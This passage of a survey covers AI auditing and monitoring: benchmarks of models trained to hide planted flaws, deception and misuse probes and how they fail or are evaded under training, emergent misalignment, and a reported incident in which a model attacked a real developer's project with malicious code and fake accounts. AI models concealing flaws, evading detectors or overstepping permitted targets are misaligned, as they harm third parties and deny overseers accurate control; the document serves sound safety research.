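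The researchers planted each flaw in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the flaw. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the flaw. The researchers then provoked the models into confessing and trained them not to confess. They trained half of the models on replies rewritten so that they didn't reveal the flaw. For the other half, they also supplied the original confessions as examples of what not to write, a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). The models trained with KTO confessed less. Combining each flaw with the two ways of planting it and the two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

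The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one more tool. At the end of each run, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the flaw. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and configuration.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding prefilling, the user's-turn trick or raw text completion (in which the model continues a text with no chat format) made no real difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for these methods, they became the best tools in the study. Text completion then reached 58.0%, the user's-turn trick 53.2% and prefilling 51.6%. Sheshadri and colleagues call this help scaffolding. It mattered partly because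 agents neglected the tools without scaffolding, never using text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target:

| How the model learned the flaw | How it learned to conceal it | Average of the five white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
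| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Rewritten replies | About level with chat alone | Modest gain |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

Tools varied widely around these averages. Activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 flaws, as did a steering vector built from prompts that draw out confessions. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty hurt the agent's performance, with a success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to flaws they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

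Autoencoders did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation came up, and an agent that could only chat with it discovered this in just 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

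Some of the weakness lies in the agent. In a model that cheats at impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming formats. This was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the flaw. More capable agents might make better use of such clues. Agents also made poor use of black-box tools. Those that could read transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program, succeeded in only 30.9% of runs. They questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

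Prompting may not always be enough, despite the strong results for scaffolded prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game, led by Jordan Taylor, in which black-box access was not sufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training and inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

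### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The success of Minder's agent also suggests that planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Brief training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of what a model represents, and can leave traces even in its activations on unrelated text. A flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model and leave no such traces.

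For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three groups of models only on examples connected with the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically good on the secret-word models. They then mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. A seemingly small choice in preparing the training data can therefore determine how well an interpretability tool scores, and a benchmark whose models are all trained with the same recipe may mostly measure the effects of that recipe.

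Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. The researchers trained these models specifically to withstand questioning, whereas a habit that nobody trained a model to hide might come out in a few hours of ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their training recipes comes closest to future frontier models, and advise testing tools on models from many recipes. A tool that cannot find a planted flaw gives little reason for confidence about natural ones, but a tool that can find planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

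### Ruling a hidden goal out

Every model in AuditBench has a flaw, and the agent has this information. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds something, but not whether an auditor can correctly conclude that there is nothing to find, which is an ability a developer needs when about to release a model.

An audit that finds no hidden goal lowers the chance that a model has one, but by how much depends on the audit's success rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 58% of these goals and never flags a model without one. It catches 116 models and passes the other 884, of which 84, or 9.5%, still have a hidden goal. This is about half the original risk of 20%. With the 22.2% success rate that AuditBench's tools averaged on the hardest type of model, 16% of the models that pass would have a hidden goal. To bring the figure below 1%, the audit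 would have to find about 96% of hidden goals.

Even these figures overstate how well a real audit would do, since the 58% allows ten guesses per run and an auditor would have to work out which one was right. Repeating the audit helps only if the misses are due to chance. None of the white-box tools helped find the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, and running them again would probably not change that.

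Tests of behaviour face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so every test is a proxy. Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse in a test than it is in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

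Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is "very unlikely" in real models, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2. Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier Claude models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the details of how these models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a stronger case if they would fail for different reasons, but the case is weaker if one blind spot affects several of them, for instance if earlier models also had flaws that the same kind of assessment missed.

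Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was over how sensitive these assessments are (METR, 2026). METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might be weakening the assessment, which had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour. Those misses are useful evidence because nobody had planted the behaviour. In the March version of the review, METR warned that similar behaviours might remain undetected, but still put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

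METR's review of the August report was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

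METR's agreement therefore depends mainly on what the models cannot yet do, and less on any search for hidden goals, white-box or black-box. That reason will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its case, the possibility that capabilities and propensities will change suddenly with scale.

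## Detecting misuse and deception while a model is in use

An audit before release examines only a sample of a model's behaviour. Once the model is in use, it receives millions of requests that no auditor has seen, and its developer needs a check that takes little enough compute to run on all of them. A second language model could read every exchange, but if it is as capable as the first, it may double the compute required. A linear probe adds almost none, because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

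### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study what each layer of a network represents. To turn one into a monitor, developers collect texts and label each 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. They record the model's activations at one layer, usually near the middle. Instead of subtracting two averages, as in the medical chatbot example, they then train a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each entry of the activation, and a constant *b*. For a text with *n* tokens and activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its score is

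*p* = σ( (*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)/*n* + *b* )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the average of this loss over all the texts:

−log *p* for a harmful text, −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one

A harmful text with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes have the most influence. The language model itself does not change.

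The developer then picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms. Because misuse is rare, even a small false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its probe catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The probe flags 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. With a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than one in a hundred would be correct.

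Developers therefore tend to send flagged requests to a slower and more accurate monitor instead of refusing them. If that monitor clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real cases, 81 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones remain flagged, and the slower monitor has processed only about 0.1% of the traffic. This assumes that the two monitors don't make the same mistakes.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when its threshold is set to raise few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

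### Misuse monitors in Claude and Gemini

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that used separate language models to screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced much of that system with a probe. They estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a monitor.

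Anthropic's probe scores a reply while Claude is writing it, so the system can stop the reply midway. This makes the probe harder to train, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss to give most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, so a low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss. They also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole exchange classified as harmful.

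In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, counting both justified and mistaken flags. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single Haiku-sized classifier reading every exchange.

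The probe mainly saved compute. A two-stage system without a probe used about eight times as much, though it refused slightly fewer requests (0.036%). The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. But its mistakes overlapped less with theirs than two separate classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other, and a two-stage system needs stages that make different mistakes.

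Google DeepMind's probes screen requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because attackers' requests look much like those from people defending their own systems. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with the harmful request buried in computer code.

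| Monitor | Benign short requests flagged | Benign long inputs flagged | Harmful short requests missed | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much each token counts | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
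| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The simple linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all tokens. If a harmful request of 20 tokens scores 5 per token, and the other 899,980 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.9999, almost the same as for harmless code. The highest-scoring ten-token window still averages 5. But the longer the input, the more likely it is that some harmless tokens score high by chance, and a variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% of the benign long inputs.

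The window probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that used Flash only when a probe's result was uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Many of these differences fall within wide error bars, and the overall error reflects Google's decision to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. Google has used the findings in the probes that now run on its public Gemini services. Conversations that become harmful over several turns remain a weakness, and no monitor in either company's tests stopped every determined attacker.

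### Apollo's deception probe and its successors

An expert can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack, but a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, which the text may not show. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest.

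The best-known attempt comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed each of a set of simple facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations under the two instructions, then tested it on quite different material, including role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%.

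In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in Apollo's code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. When they corrected this, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

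They then tested Apollo's recipe and three other detectors on 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie about trivia they knew. One of the other detectors was a new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when the model is asked after its answer whether it lied. Another was a language model that judged the written reasoning. All four detectors did better on more capable models.

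Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, much like the models in AuditBench. They scored each detection method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The median score for Apollo's recipe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and the median for Did-You-Lie fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The judge reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed.

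Some of the collapse came from the threshold. The AUROC for Apollo's recipe fell to 0.75, so its scores still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When a model was prompted, but not trained, to hide what it knew about the user's gender, Apollo's recipe was already at chance, while Did-You-Lie still scored 0.85. Apparently, Apollo's training data didn't cover this kind of lie, and fine-tuning had weakened the signal that Did-You-Lie relied on.

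Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, got much better results on mostly the same models in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. In most of them the evidence is in the transcript itself, such as a tool result that the model misreports, so labelling doesn't require guessing what the model believes. Their best probes read six layers and every token of the final exchange, while Apollo's read a single layer.

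The team first tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's score after "Yes" with its score after "No". On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions. The gap could be much wider at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model used as a monitor. However, the researchers set the thresholds for that false positive rate on the test data, which inflates every detector's results, and the rival monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning.

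The second test used pairs of models in which both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. The transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that reads text could not tell them apart. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The lowest was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics, which may not have believed it had the goal.

A much simpler method, which requires no activations, did as well on this test. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. The probe's advantage over the baseline is therefore clearer for sabotage by agents than for hidden goals.

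### Correlates of deception

A probe can learn to use any difference between its two sets of training examples, even one unrelated to deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, identified lies about science and history perfectly. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected only the prompt template.

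von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight earlier probes. They collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the two well. However, the system prompt alone gave the label away, so the researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt.

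They also tested whether the probes were tracking how well an answer followed instructions. In one example, the model is asked "What is 7+6?" and told to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one. An AUROC near 0 means the probe consistently ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

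| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie follow-up questions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat: paired true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
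| New probe: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In most training sets, dishonest replies also depart from what developers taught the model to do, and the probes detected that departure. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, since the DolusChat probe had the largest training set of the eight and one of the worst scores on obedience.

One possible remedy is to choose training examples that break the link, as von Klinski and colleagues did for the new probe. They added questions where the system prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so that the true answer is the disobedient one. The probe scored perfectly on obedience, as expected given that they designed the training data for that purpose, but it also did best on the character test, which they had not trained it on. They expect that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all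 three of their tests for known shortcuts but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes a similar case for models that learned to deceive because training rewarded it. At the final layer, probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had an AUROC near zero, so they ranked answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000, so the correct answer was still readable from the activations. The paper stresses that this result concerns what a probe can decode and does not establish that the model believes or uses that answer.

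### When the inputs or the model change

Even a probe that tracks the right thing can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Google's did on long ones. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes can exceed an AUROC of 0.96 on clean benchmarks and still break down under changes that include eight shifts of style. Broader training data helps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that sabotage detection kept improving up to the full size of their training set. Restricting what a probe reads can also help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) finds the directions along which activations vary most as a model plays different roles. Probes restricted to those directions carried over to new datasets better than probes on the raw activations.

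A probe can also work when a model plays one role and fail when it plays another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictitious cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for free users. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false positive rate of 2%. When a free user asked, the probe caught only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the role the model plays for free users might not "believe" it has the goal. A developer who questions a model before release could therefore miss a goal that appears only in another role. This is less of a problem for a monitor that runs continuously, because it can read the activations while the model is playing the harmful role.

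Further training can change a model enough that a probe stops working on it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which a deception probe's score fell to 0.261, below chance, after reinforcement learning that had never targeted the probe. Developers usually respond by refitting the probe on the updated model, but this works only for some probes. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found that a refitted probe for cheating on the task itself still separated dishonest code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. *Honesty Is a Race* also describes a study in which reinforcement learning rotated the direction a probe relied on, though a refitted probe was as accurate as before. A developer who updates a model without retesting its probes can't be sure they still work.

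### Training against a probe

A developer could use a probe that detects lying as a training signal, penalising the model whenever the probe fires, but the model might then learn to avoid detection and keep lying. In 2016, Alain and Bengio wondered what would happen if training discouraged some layers from being useful to linear classifiers, and remarked that the probes would then no longer be "non-invasive". Researchers have since used probes in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, uses probes for deception, flattery and hallucination as interventions during reinforcement learning.

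Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this happens. They trained a probe on 5% of a set of 65,000 paired true and false replies, the DolusChat data. The probe then helped to label the rest, with a value of 1 for a true reply, 2 for a lie that it missed and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie is worth

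2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

which is less than the value of the truth as soon as *t* exceeds one third. A model that cannot tell which lies will escape should therefore settle on honesty. But if the probe catches 80% of lies, the other 20% are still worth 2 each, and a model that discovers what they have in common does better by lying.

The results fit this reasoning. With a method called GRPO, in which the model generates its own replies and can stumble on lies that work, some trained models lied more than 85% of the time. GRPO did produce honest models when the probe caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of replies and explores much less, the models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. (The researchers also tried a detector built on sparse autoencoder features, which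 generally did worse than one on raw activations.)

The experiment tests only part of the concern. The probe read the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only by learning to write lies that the probe missed, not by rearranging its own activations. Rearrangement is a greater risk when the developer trains through the probe, because the training method then calculates how to change each activation to lower the probe's score. When the score is used only as a reward, the training method has much less information about what to change. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2026 finding that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was part of the reward, as long as the training method could not calculate changes through the probe.

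Leaving the probe out of training altogether is safer still. *Honesty Is a Race* fits a probe beforehand and uses it only to read the finished models. After reinforcement learning, some models gave the same verdict every time, but the probe still picked up information that their answers no longer conveyed.

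## Explaining why a model misbehaved, and correcting it

After a monitor or an audit catches a model misbehaving, the developer has to decide what to change. Deleting a batch of bad training examples may be enough if they caused the fault, but a fault that comes from what training rewards will probably return in the next model.

### When narrow training makes a model bad in general

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The training examples had nothing to do with violence or politics, but afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Models trained this way have written fantasies of world domination and named Hitler as their ideal dinner guest. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

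OpenAI then showed that the effect also appears after training on wrong answers in fields other than code, during reinforcement learning of reasoning models, and in models with no safety training. One possible explanation is that a model trained to write insecure code learns to play the sort of character who would write it, which affects its behavior beyond coding.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that character inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used model diffing, which means comparing a model's internals before and after further training:

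1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base version, which had learned only to predict text, to get a dictionary of features.
2. Run the same prompts through the original model and the misaligned one, and measure how much each feature's average activation changed.
3. Rank the features by the size of the change.
4. Steer the original model with the top features, one at a time, and check whether its answers become misaligned.

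The fourth step matters because a feature can change for reasons unrelated to the misbehavior. For example, training a model on thousands of code samples may make its code features more active, even if those features have nothing to do with malice.

Feature 10 pushed the original model furthest towards misalignment. In GPT-4o's pre-training data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chatbot conversations, it was especially active on jailbreak prompts meant to make the assistant adopt another persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering misaligned models away from it made them behave better, so the feature influences the behaviour as well as predicting it.

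In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most in misaligned models. Turning some of these back up, one at a time, re-aligned the models. So the training that misaligned the models seems to have weakened their ordinary assistant persona as well as strengthening a villainous one.

OpenAI reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 30 steps of training on 120 benign examples. The model's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0%. This fits the persona account, because a model should need less data to switch between characters it already represents than to learn a new one. A developer could have done the same retraining without knowing about any feature, but the feature provides an explanation and something to measure besides answers to a fixed set of test questions.

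### The same search in open models

Nobody outside OpenAI can run that search on GPT-4o, but Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen ran a similar one on two smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They found features that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of both models, and describe the result as a partial replication. They did most of the work in May 2025, in parallel with OpenAI's, as part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done something similar. Their result is better evidence than a second run by OpenAI's team would be, although they too had ties to a large laboratory.

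They usefully checked for random variation by repeating the training with different random seeds and taking the 100 features that changed most in each run. Between 93% and 100% of these were among the top 200 in the other runs. However, as Arditi points out, the runs all used one kind of training data, bad medical advice, whereas OpenAI compared many. A feature that changes in every run might therefore have more to do with the medical subject matter than with malicious behavior.

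Arditi and Chen released their code, and their autoencoders are on Neuronpedia.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with the medicine problem through a comparison that cancels out feature shifts that come merely from training on a particular subject, leaving the shifts specific to the misaligned examples. The method keeps the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area. The researchers then pick by hand the ones that look relevant, such as features for manipulative language, a mocking tone or refusals, and give priority to those that recur across subjects.

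They use these features for data attribution, tracing a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. A developer could screen a dataset this way before training on it, as an early warning. The screen would catch only the kinds of bad character that somebody had thought to list, and the selection by hand relies heavily on judgement.

### The attack on a real software project

Unlike Betley's team, which knew what it had trained its model on, the investigators in the most closely studied incident of 2026 began with only the model's behaviour.

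In July 2026, AISI tested several models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

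In the worst run, after the permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a GitHub project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never did, and AISI found no real harm. Some of the exercises were also faulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for these exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs.

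Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it believed this, the attack was largely a factual mistake, and better evidence that they were real should have stopped it. The investigators tested this by replaying the run with such evidence.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's version in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The team restarted the run when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary to say in up to 16 ways that the developer and the internet were real. A second model invented the responses to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the outside world. In separate replays, the team asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

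After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on how the question is worded. When the team asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

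Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes Anthropic's own replays. Anthropic had also studied an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during another exercise. The table covers both incidents.

| Incident | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
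| GitHub | 16 edits saying that the developer and the internet were real | Kept attacking in 25 of 25 replays |
| GitHub | The same edits, plus a section saying not to attack | Kept attacking in 3 of 25 |
| GitHub | A warning about harm to real people, before the attack began | Began it in 13% of replays, against 83% without the warning |
| GitHub | Proof that the developers were real, after the attack began | Stopped in 5%, against 2% without the proof |
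| PyPI | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next step | Stopped in 90% |
| PyPI | The same reminder, three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |

The timing of the information mattered most. A warning worked well before Mythos 5 had committed to a course of action and hardly at all afterwards, and even a direct instruction was much less effective after three more steps. Anthropic calls this momentum. It may also explain why AISI's edits failed where Anthropic's early warning succeeded, since AISI's replays began with the attack already prepared. Momentum can't be the whole cause, because other models in the same position mostly did not attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three of them began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5 from the same point.

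### What the model believed, and why

In July, Anthropic said that Claude apparently attacked real systems in the PyPI incident because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had shown each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise a real system, but hardly ever did once it had a plan that depended on the system being simulated.

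AISI found a similar bias. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for the developer being simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real projects do. They found no equally bad argument for the developer being real, and they call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 did it more than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain it.

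In the PyPI case, Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder and the template lens to check whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The results "weakly suggested" that some statements were inconsistent with the internal state or more confident than it justified. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence, but says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. AISI's account of the GitHub attack is based on behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, and its team acknowledges that the last two come from the model under investigation.

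White-box methods made a modest contribution here, in a case where monitoring the model's reasoning had a known weakness. Anthropic found that one of its reasoning monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

AISI hypothesises that the behaviour arose because training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. It calls its evidence relatively indirect because it doesn't know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic, which does know, found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate didn't rise as training went on. This counts against the simplest form of AISI's hypothesis, but doesn't rule out that training preserved a bias the model already had.

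Anthropic doesn't know the cause, but it has some evidence that a remedy works. Adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a test that the exercises hadn't covered. Newer models also did much better in AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, so AISI can't say how much of the improvement is real. One way to find out would be to suppress their internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and run the scenarios again.

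### Editing a fact

Retraining changes a model's parameters without targeting particular ones. For a narrower fault, such as an outdated fact or knowledge of how to make a weapon, a developer may prefer to change only the parameters responsible. Knowledge editing tries to locate those parameters and then edit them. The best-known version is described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022).

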